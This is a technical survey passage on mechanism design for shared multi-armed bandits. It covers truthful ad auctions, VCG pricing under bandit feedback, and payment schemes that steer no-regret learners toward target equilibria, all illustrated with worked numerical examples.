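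Jehiel and Moldovanu proved in 2001 that a mechanism generally cannot achieve both efficiency and honest reporting when players hold independent, multidimensional evidence that affects one another's rewards. Evidence about several arms is multidimensional, but it is not independent if the players have sampled the same arms, so a designer may be able to check their reports against each other.

### Why truthful auctions learn slowly

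Requiring honest reports can also slow learning, even if players have nothing to report about the arms. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) studies auctions for a single advertising slot. Each advertiser knows how much a click is worth to it, but nobody knows how often users will click on each ad. Advertisers bid once at the start, then the designer shows one ad per round and collects payments at the end.

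If honest bidding must be best for every possible sequence of clicks, standard auction theory fixes the payments almost completely. An advertiser's payment depends on how many clicks it would have received at every lower bid. But with a lower bid, the designer might have shown another ad in some early round, and a click on that ad might have changed every later choice. The designer cannot calculate the payment because it never saw whether users would have clicked on the ads it didn't show.

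With two advertisers, a deterministic mechanism can obtain honest reports only if it separates exploration from the use of bids. If a round's result can influence later choices, the bids must not affect which ad appears in that round, so the designer cannot use UCB, which would take the bids into account while exploring. This result assumes that multiplying all bids by the same number does not change which ads appear.

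A truthful mechanism's welfare loss over T rounds is then at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case, while ordinary bandit algorithms lose about √T. The gap is even larger when one ad is clearly the best, because ordinary algorithms then lose only about log T, while a truthful mechanism that keeps its worst-case loss near T^(2/3) still loses nearly that much. With more than two advertisers, the proof also assumes that changing one advertiser's bid cannot move a round from a second advertiser to a third.

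A simple mechanism matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It is the try-then-commit rule from the single-player problem, except that the designer commits to the ad whose bid times estimated click rate is highest.

Narahari (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, reduces the loss to order log T by not counting losses from ads within a margin Δ of the best. This is reasonable if the designer doesn't care about near-ties, but the mechanism could still lose almost Δ in every round by showing such an ad.

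### Replacing unseen clicks with a lottery

Randomisation can restore the √T rate without ignoring near-ties. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) starts with a bandit rule that never gives an advertiser fewer clicks for raising its bid. The mechanism randomly lowers each bid with a small probability, then runs the rule only once. The outcome for an advertiser whose bid was lowered serves as a sample of what would have happened at lower bids.

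Advertisers normally pay their full bid for each click. If the mechanism lowers each bid with probability 1%, an advertiser whose bid was lowered also gets a rebate of 100 times its original bid for each click it received. These rebates bring the average payment to exactly the amount that makes honest bidding best. An honest advertiser never loses money, whichever bids are lowered.

The difficulty is that payments can vary widely. Suppose an advertiser bids 0.50 and receives 1,000 clicks. It usually pays 500, but if the mechanism has lowered its bid, it receives a net 49,500. If the mechanism lowers bids less often, less welfare is lost but the rebates are larger. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no conversion of this kind offers a better trade-off in the worst case. The mechanism would suit a designer who has large reserves and whose advertisers care only about averages.

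Another option is to require honesty only within each round. *Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) takes this approach for advertisers who bid for users with changing characteristics. Each auction is truthful given the current estimates of click rates, so the designer can keep updating those estimates. But an advertiser who looks ahead may still bid untruthfully to influence later estimates.

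### Learning the prices as well as the allocation

Players in a shared bandit may not know their values at the start. In *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) let each player report its reward after every round. The designer estimates values from these reports and tries to reproduce the allocation and prices that VCG would give for the true values.

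Finding the best allocation is easier than finding the right prices. In the example at the start of this section, the first player's price depends on how much the second would get from A. The second player is never on A under the efficient allocation, so the designer has to send it there to learn the price. Each trial reduces welfare by 0.10. As with the try-then-commit rule, balancing the welfare lost in trials against the remaining error gives total losses of order T^(2/3).

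Kandasamy and colleagues prove that, even if every player is honest, this rate is unavoidable for the largest of three losses relative to exact VCG: the loss in welfare (multiplied by the number of players), the players' combined loss, and the designer's loss. The designer can shift pricing errors between itself and the players, but it cannot make both its own loss and theirs small.

The algorithm alternates free trials of every arm with rounds in which players pay, and the free trials become rarer over time. In the two-arm example, the free trials would take up about 2% of a million rounds. If the designer learns only from the free trials, a player can gain at most order T^(2/3) over T rounds by lying, whatever the others do. If the designer learns from every round, the algorithm is less likely to overcharge players, but the guarantee on honesty is weaker and holds only if the others are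 honest.

In both versions, the average gain from lying goes to zero. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins point out that under approximate guarantees like this, a player may still tell a large lie for a small gain, and may have more reason to lie if it expects others to. The guarantees are therefore most useful when finding a profitable lie takes more effort than the gain justifies.

### Paying agents with private costs

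The designer's task is easier when it sees the rewards and only the cost of choosing an arm is private. *Socially-Optimal Mechanism Design for Incentivized Online Learning* (Wang, Gao and Huang, 2021) studies this case. A designer who cannot use the arms pays agents to do so, as a sensor operator might pay spectrum owners to carry its data. The designer receives the rewards, while the agents care only about their pay and their costs.

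Each agent's cost for each arm is drawn in every round from a fixed distribution, independently of earlier rounds. The designer knows neither the costs nor their distributions. Agents bid their costs, and the designer uses UCB estimates of the rewards to find the assignment with the highest reward minus cost. At most one agent can use an arm in each round, so crowding never arises.

An agent's pay equals the estimated reward from its arm minus the loss its presence causes the rest of the group. If an arm has an estimated reward of 0.9 and two agents have costs of 0.3 and 0.5, the agent with the lower cost gets the job. The other agent could have produced a net 0.4, so the first receives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and keeps 0.2 after costs. Once an agent has the job, its own bid does not affect its pay. With more agents, the designer is more likely to find one with a low cost, and the second-lowest bid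 is usually lower too. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, average pay for one job falls from 0.67 with two agents to 0.18 with ten.

The loss in welfare grows only as √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The T^(2/3) bound for advertising auctions does not apply because agents submit new bids in every round, and honest bidding has to be their best choice only within that round, given the current estimates. The designer can calculate the payments from those estimates without knowing what would have happened if earlier bids had been different.

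The designer may lose money while it learns. UCB assigns an untested arm the highest possible reward, 1, so an agent with no competitors receives 1 for trying it even if the arm is worth only 0.2. Wang and colleagues show that the total deficit also grows no faster than √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

Far-sighted agents could still manipulate the scheme. The designer and each agent agree on the maximum share of rounds the agent should work, and the designer gradually reduces the pay of agents who exceed their share. An agent might therefore overstate its cost today to save its share for rounds when its cost is lower.

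### Checking reports against each other

If only the players see the evidence, the designer can pay them according to how well their reports agree. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies such a scheme for agents who label images. In its example, looking at an image costs an agent 0.1. Agents care only about the current round's pay and have no stake in what the designer does with their reports.

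Suppose half the images show cats and half show tigers, and each agent who looks is right 90% of the time. An agent who sees a cat believes with probability 0.82 that another agent sees one too. Suppose also that agents receive 1 if their reports agree and lose 1 if they disagree. If the other agent is honest, an agent who looks and reports honestly expects 0.54 after subtracting the 0.1 cost of looking, compared with 0 for guessing and −0.74 for looking and then lying.

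A designer who knows these probabilities can reduce the payments to ±5/32, which on average exactly cover an agent's cost. But if agents are right only 80% of the time, their expected payment is only 0.056, so they stop looking at the images. The larger payments still work at that accuracy.

The designer in this model starts without knowing how the agents' observations are related, so it overpays at first and cuts the payments as it learns. It needs true labels from another source during a short initial phase, after which it keeps agents honest with high probability. Its total overpayment for N agents over T rounds is of order N√T, up to logarithmic factors, and Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive mechanism can do better in the worst case.

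Players in a shared bandit do have a stake in how the designer uses their reports. Suppose an arm's mean reward is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and two players each try it once. Their results are related in the same way as the labels above. If a player could gain 0.45 by hiding a success, keeping that player honest would require a reward of at least 0.35 when the two reports agree and an equal penalty when they disagree.

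The checks also become less useful as players learn. Once everyone knows that the arm's mean is 0.9, one player's success carries no information about the other's next result. Honest and lying players then expect the same report from the other player, so the designer cannot use agreement to tell them apart.

This problem disappears if players on the same arm see the same reward, as in the splitting model, because honest reports then always match. But an efficient allocation often puts players on different arms, where nobody else sees their rewards. In the original two-arm example, putting both players on A to check a report would reduce welfare by 0.30 each time.

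## Can temporary payments steer players known only to have low regret?

The mechanisms in the previous section require players to report what they know. A designer can instead watch which arms players choose and pay them accordingly. If players keep their regret low, these payments can move them to a better outcome and then shrink almost to zero. This works only if players have no reason to leave that outcome once the payments stop.

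Suppose arm A has mean 0.9 as before, but arm B now has mean 0.5, and two players on the same arm split its reward. A player whose rival is on A gets 0.50 from B and 0.45 from A, so using different arms is an equilibrium, with total welfare of 1.4. But the players may instead each choose A with probability 13/14, which makes the expected reward from either arm about 0.48. Neither player then has any regret on average, yet total welfare is only 0.96. Michou and colleagues' result on independent learning shows that players can settle on symmetric equilibria of this kind.

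### The steering problem

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who chooses a target equilibrium and tries to steer players to it with payments that depend on what they do in each round. Payments cannot be negative, so the designer cannot charge tolls. The designer assumes only that each player's regret, with payments counted as part of the player's reward, grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

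Steering succeeds if the average payment per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, and so does the gap between how often each outcome occurs and how often it would occur at the target. Total payments may keep growing, as long as they grow more slowly than T.

The low-regret assumption ensures that players explore, because a player who never tries a better arm has high regret. The assumption therefore excludes the myopic players in the first section who ignore B forever.

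### Why a fixed budget is not enough

No fixed total budget, however large, can guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players can coordinate on a good option or a worse one. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the designer has to offer a player more than 1/2 to leave the worse option while the other player stays.

Suppose the designer can spend M in total. For the first M² rounds, the players choose any equilibrium of the game with payments included, so they have no regret. After that, they both choose the worse option whenever doing so is an equilibrium under the current payments. When it is not, some combination of choices must carry a payment of more than 1/2, and the players choose that combination to collect the money. This can happen at most 2M times before the budget runs out. No other rounds add to their regret, so their total regret stays below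 a fixed multiple of M, which is smaller than √T because more than M² rounds have passed.

These players have low regret, but they choose the worse option in all but at most M² + 2M rounds. If M is 100, they choose something else in at most 10,200 rounds, even if the game lasts a billion rounds.

The proof concerns guarantees that must hold for every low-regret player, but few real learners would behave this way. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues used CFR+, a learning algorithm developed for games such as poker. In most of the games they tried, payments of at most eight times the highest reward brought the players exactly to the target after a finite number of rounds.

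### Promises that the designer need not pay

The payment rule for steering builds on *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011). The paper's first example is a shared bandit with known arms. Two players choose between a fast service provider worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and if they choose the same provider, each gets half its value. The designer promises the first player 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second player 10 if both choose the slow one.

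The fast provider is now better for the first player whatever the second does, and the slow provider is better for the second whatever the first does. They choose different providers, so the designer pays nothing. The promises work only if the designer can see both choices and the players believe the designer would pay.

A k-implementation is a set of promises that costs the designer at most k when players respond as intended. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest cost of a target is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by deviating alone, so a target costs nothing exactly when it is already an equilibrium. With arms worth 0.9 and 0.3, the player on A gains nothing by switching and the player on B gains 0.15, so keeping them on separate arms costs 0.15. With arms worth 0.9 and 0.5, neither player gains by switching, so the cost is zero.

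This result assumes that players avoid any choice that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Low regret does not guarantee this, because a player can use either of two arms without regret if both give it the same reward at the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small bonus, α, for choosing the target action. A player who chooses it is paid α if all the others choose their target actions too, and 1 + α otherwise. Rewards are between 0 and 1, so the extra 1 covers any loss the player could suffer when others deviate.

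The table applies this rule to the arms worth 0.9 and 0.5. The target is for the first player to choose A and the second to choose B. The last column gives smaller payments that also work here.

| First player, second player | Rewards | Payments under the general rule | Smaller payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (target) | 0.90, 0.50 | α, α | 0, 0 |
| A, A | 0.45, 0.45 | 1 + α, 0 | 0.10, 0 |
| B, B | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 1 + α | 0, 0.70 |
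| B, A | 0.50, 0.90 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

### How fast the payments fade

Under the general rule, the target action is better than any other by at least α in every round, whatever the other players do. A player who departs from it in a fraction f of the rounds therefore has regret of at least αfT. If each player's regret is at most R, then

f ≤ R/(αT).

With n players, someone departs in at most a fraction nR/(αT) of the rounds. A player receives α when everyone follows the target and at most 1 more when someone else departs, so its average payment is at most

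α + nR/(αT).

A larger bonus brings players to the target sooner but costs more once they are there. The bound reaches its minimum of 2√(nR/T) when α = √(nR/T). For learners whose regret grows as √T, this choice makes both the average payment and the share of rounds away from the target of order T^(−1/4).

If two players each have regret of at most 1,000 after a million rounds, the best bonus is about 0.045. With that bonus, both players follow the target in at least 95.5% of the rounds, so average welfare is at least 1.36, compared with 0.96 in the symmetric equilibrium. The designer pays the two players a combined total of at most 0.13 per round.

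The designer can spend much less if it knows the rewards. With the smaller payments in the table, the target action is always better by at least 0.05, even without a bonus. Each player departs from it in at most 20,000 of the million rounds, so total payments are at most 20,000 × (0.10 + 0.70) = 16,000, or 0.016 per round. Average payments and departures per round now both fall as T^(−1/2), because players lose by leaving the target even when the designer pays nothing.

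### When the payments have to continue

If B is worth only 0.3, payments for separation can never be phased out. Suppose the players separate in nearly every round and the player on B receives an average payment of p. It earns 0.30 + p per round, but would have earned at least 0.45 by always choosing A. Its regret therefore grows by at least 0.15 − p per round, so it can stay low only if p is at least 0.15.

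Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allow for targets of this kind in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*. The designer's result is the value of its own objective minus what it pays. They define a correlated equilibrium with payments, in which the designer sends each player a private signal and pays enough to make following it worthwhile, permanently if necessary. Even if the designer knows the game exactly, its average result can exceed the value of the best such equilibrium by at most order T^(−1/2). Without initially knowing the players' rewards, it can still come within order T^(−1/4) of that value.

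In the two-arm example, suppose the designer wants to maximize welfare minus payments. If B has mean b, below 0.45, separating the players raises welfare by b and requires a payment of 0.45 − b in every round, so it is worthwhile when b is above 0.225. At b = 0.3, welfare minus payments is 1.05, compared with 0.90 if both players stay on A.

A permanent toll can reach the same allocation. The earlier toll of 0.45 on A collects 0.45 per round when the players separate, while the subsidy costs the designer 0.15 per round. However, the toll doesn't ensure that players separate, and welfare is only 0.90 if both randomise.

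The designer can use the toll to make separation an equilibrium and temporary payments to bring the players to it. Suppose the designer also pays a player 0.60 for staying on its assigned arm when the other player has left theirs. The assigned arm is then always better by 0.30. If each player's regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, each leaves its assigned arm at most 333 times, so the designer pays out at most 400 in total. The toll brings in at least about 4,200 in those rounds.

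### Paths the designer cannot see

When each round is a single choice of arm, the designer needs to see only which arm each player chose, not their rewards. Steering is harder when a round has several stages and the designer sees only the decisions that players reached. For example, if a radio senses a channel before deciding whether to transmit, the designer sees what the radio did after the reading it got, but not what it would have done after a different one.

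Zhang and colleagues show how this can make any fixed limit on payments too low. In their example, each of n players plans to choose either Stag or Hare. In most rounds, one randomly chosen player acts alone and gets 1/2 for Hare or nothing for Stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), the players instead act one after another. All get 1 if everyone chooses Stag, but the round ends at the first Hare and nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing Stag is an equilibrium and gives the highest welfare, but everyone choosing Hare is also an equilibrium.

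Suppose everyone is choosing Hare. A player who switches to Stag loses 1/2 whenever it acts alone, an expected loss of 1/(2(n + 1)) per round. If the designer pays for Stag when the player acts alone, it must keep paying at the target, where players also choose Stag. The designer could instead pay a player who starts a group round with Stag when the next player chooses Hare. These payments would stop at the target, but a player who switches would receive one with probability only 1/(n(n + 1)) per round. Each payment must therefore be at least n/2 to cover the loss. With 20 players, that is ten times the highest reward, and no fixed limit on payments is enough for every group size.

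The designer can still succeed if the limit on payments grows with T. Zhang and colleagues pay a bonus that shrinks with T when everyone follows the target, and an amount that grows with T to those who follow it when someone else does not. For players with regret of order √T, the largest payment grows as T^(1/8), the average payment falls as T^(−1/8), and the distance from the target falls as T^(−1/4). If the designer can see players' full plans, including what they would have done on paths that nobody took, a fixed payment limit is enough, and the average payment and the distance from the target both fall as T^(−1/4).

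### When players need recommendations

Payments alone may not be enough to reach a target in which players randomise. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 otherwise. The designer wants them to randomise, so that they match only half the time. But low-regret players can play an equilibrium without randomisation whenever the current payments allow one. To prevent them from matching all the time, the designer has to keep paying substantial amounts.

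Private recommendations solve this problem. With arms A and B worth 0.9 and 0.5, the designer could toss a coin each round to decide which player to send to A and which to B, and tell each player privately. A player told to use B expects 0.50 there and 0.45 from joining the other player on A, so following the recommendation is an equilibrium. Each player then averages 0.70, whereas with fixed places one always gets 0.90 and the other 0.50. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can add promises of payment that make following such recommendations best for each player, whatever the others do, without paying anything when everyone follows them.

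Zhang and colleagues extend their steering results to recommendations by treating "follow the recommendation" as the target action. Players must then have low regret against this option as well as against fixed choices. They also show that a designer who knows the players' rewards and sees their full plans can compute the best equilibrium while steering players toward it. In that case, the average payment and the distance from the target fall more slowly, as T^(−1/6).

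### Learning the rewards while steering

A designer who does not know the rewards can try to infer them from how players respond to payments. This is difficult with low-regret players because their past results can affect their responses. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out, a player who has so far done better than any fixed arm could ignore new offers for a long time before its regret became positive. A designer using an ordinary binary search might mistake this for a refusal.

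The solution is to set payments that keep the player's total reward as low as possible while the player tries to raise it. In the long run, the average payments cancel the differences between the arms' rewards. If a player gets 0.45 from A and 0.30 from B, payments for B average 0.15 more than payments for A. Without payments, the task can be impossible. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a designer that can influence a learner with unknown rewards only through its own moves in the game. The designer generally cannot discover those rewards unless it knows how the learner learns or can rely on other restrictions.

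In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) make binary search work by having the designer label each test with a new context. Each player keeps a separate learning record for every context, so regret from earlier tests does not carry over.

Suppose the designer wants to know how much it must pay the second player to use B when the first uses A. It pays the first player 2 for choosing A, which makes A the first player's best choice whatever else happens. It then tests two payments to the second player, one a quarter and the other three-quarters of the way through the range of possible amounts. If both players use their intended arms in at least 75% of a test's rounds, the payment was about enough. If they do so in at most 25%, it was about enough or too low. Any result in between is inconclusive, but at least one test will give a clear answer because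 the two payments cannot both be that close to the required amount.

With arms worth 0.9 and 0.3, the required payment is 0.15, and the first two tests use payments of 0.25 and 0.75. The second test is certain to show that 0.75 is enough, which lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.80. If the first test also gives a clear result, the limit falls to 0.30. Each pair of tests removes at least a tenth of the range.

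If a player's regret within a context of N rounds is at most √N, the first two tests take 9,216 rounds each. Once the range has narrowed to 0.1, each test takes about 920,000 rounds. The number of rounds needed to find the payment to within ε grows as 1/ε², which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In Scheid and colleagues' first model, where the player responds to each offer as if it were the last, ten offers are enough to find the payment to within 0.001.

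Yorulmaz and Başar combine these tests with steering in multi-stage games, where the designer sees only the path that players take. The designer tests payments in some rounds and uses the rest to steer, updating its recommendations as it learns. The distance from recommended play and the designer's shortfall from the best equilibrium both fall as T^(−1/4), and average payments fall as T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a designer could find the best equilibrium while steering under these conditions, even with known rewards.

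These rates describe very long games. In a million rounds, the schedule allows about 31,600 rounds for testing. That is enough for three tests of 9,216 rounds, but multi-stage games require longer tests. With two players, the bonus for following recommendations is 0.18, and a player who follows when the other does not receives a payment of about 90 times the highest reward. Reducing the bound on average payments by a factor of ten takes 10^8 times as many rounds.

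In the main experiment, two players choose Stag or Hare at the same time, and both get the highest reward if they both choose Stag. Over 20 runs, players began to follow recommendations after the first few updates, while the recommendations improved more slowly. The reported averages cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out what the designer paid during the tests.

The method also assumes that players keep separate records for tests with different labels. A player who learns in one test that A is crowded would normally remember it in the next, whatever label the designer used. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) makes the same assumption for players who receive different signals. Yorulmaz and Başar call relaxing it an important direction for further work.

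The benchmark is the best equilibrium without payments. When arm A is worth 0.9 and the other arm 0.3, the only such equilibrium has both players on A, so the method would steer them both there. To separate them, the designer would need a lasting payment or a toll.

### Players who foresee the scheme

A player's regret is calculated with the other players' choices held fixed, so it doesn't include how they would have reacted if the player had behaved differently. A player with low regret may therefore be able to earn more by influencing what the others learn.

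Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each report their rewards to a learning program, or agent, that plays for them. In one example, the first user has an action that is best whatever the other does, and reporting rewards honestly earns that user 2 per round. If the user instead reports that one outcome of their other action is worth 5 rather than 1, the agent uses both actions equally often. The other user's agent adapts, and the first user's true reward rises to 3, and larger exaggerations bring it close to 3.5. Both agents have low regret measured by the rewards their users reported.

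The same can happen with arms worth 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose honest agents settle on choosing A with probability 13/14, so each user gets 0.48. If one user tells its agent that B is worthless, that agent always chooses A and the other agent learns to use B. The first user then gets 0.90 and the second gets 0.50. This lie happens to produce the efficient allocation, but if both users tell it, both agents always choose A and each user gets 0.45.

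Users can all end up worse off when each misreports to its own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two firms in the same market, where more production by either firm lowers the price for both. Each has a production cost of 1/2 per unit and earns 1/36 if both report it honestly to their agents. One firm can raise its profit to 1/32 by reporting a cost of 3/8 while the other stays honest, because its agent then produces more and the rival's agent produces less. When each firm's report is its best response to the other's, both report 2/5 and earn 1/50, which is 28% less than if both were honest.

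An auction that is incentive compatible for people who bid directly is not always so for people who bid through agents. Kolumbus and Nisan report that users gain by misinforming their bidding agents in second-price auctions, where direct bidders do best by bidding honestly. In first-price auctions, where direct bidders do better by bidding below their true values, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

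A designer who infers rewards from agents' choices can be manipulated in the same way. A user can raise its payment by telling its agent that B is worth only 0.05 instead of 0.30, much as the far-sighted player pretended to need 0.40 instead of 0.15 to use B. Requiring low regret in every context does not prevent this, because the agent does have low regret when measured by the rewards it was given. The requirement would rule out the manipulation if regret were measured by the user's true rewards.

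Users can also collude to exploit the designer's promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz warn about this, and their example is vulnerable to it. If both players choose the fast provider, they share 6 and collect the promised 10, for a total of 16. They would have earned a total of 10 by choosing different providers.

Low-regret agents would not collude like this on their own, because one of them would do better by leaving. But Kolumbus and colleagues show that users can benefit from having their agents pay one another. Under the general steering rule for arms worth 0.9 and 0.5, the first user could have its agent pay the second agent slightly more than 0.05 + α per round to join it on A. The second agent would be no worse off than at the target, and the first would collect 1 + α from the designer each round, ending up with about 1.40 instead of 0.90 + α.

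The smaller payments in the table prevent this. Including the designer's payment, the players get a total of 1.00 if both are on A and 1.20 if both are on B. They get 1.40 by separating, so neither can afford to pay the other to end the split.
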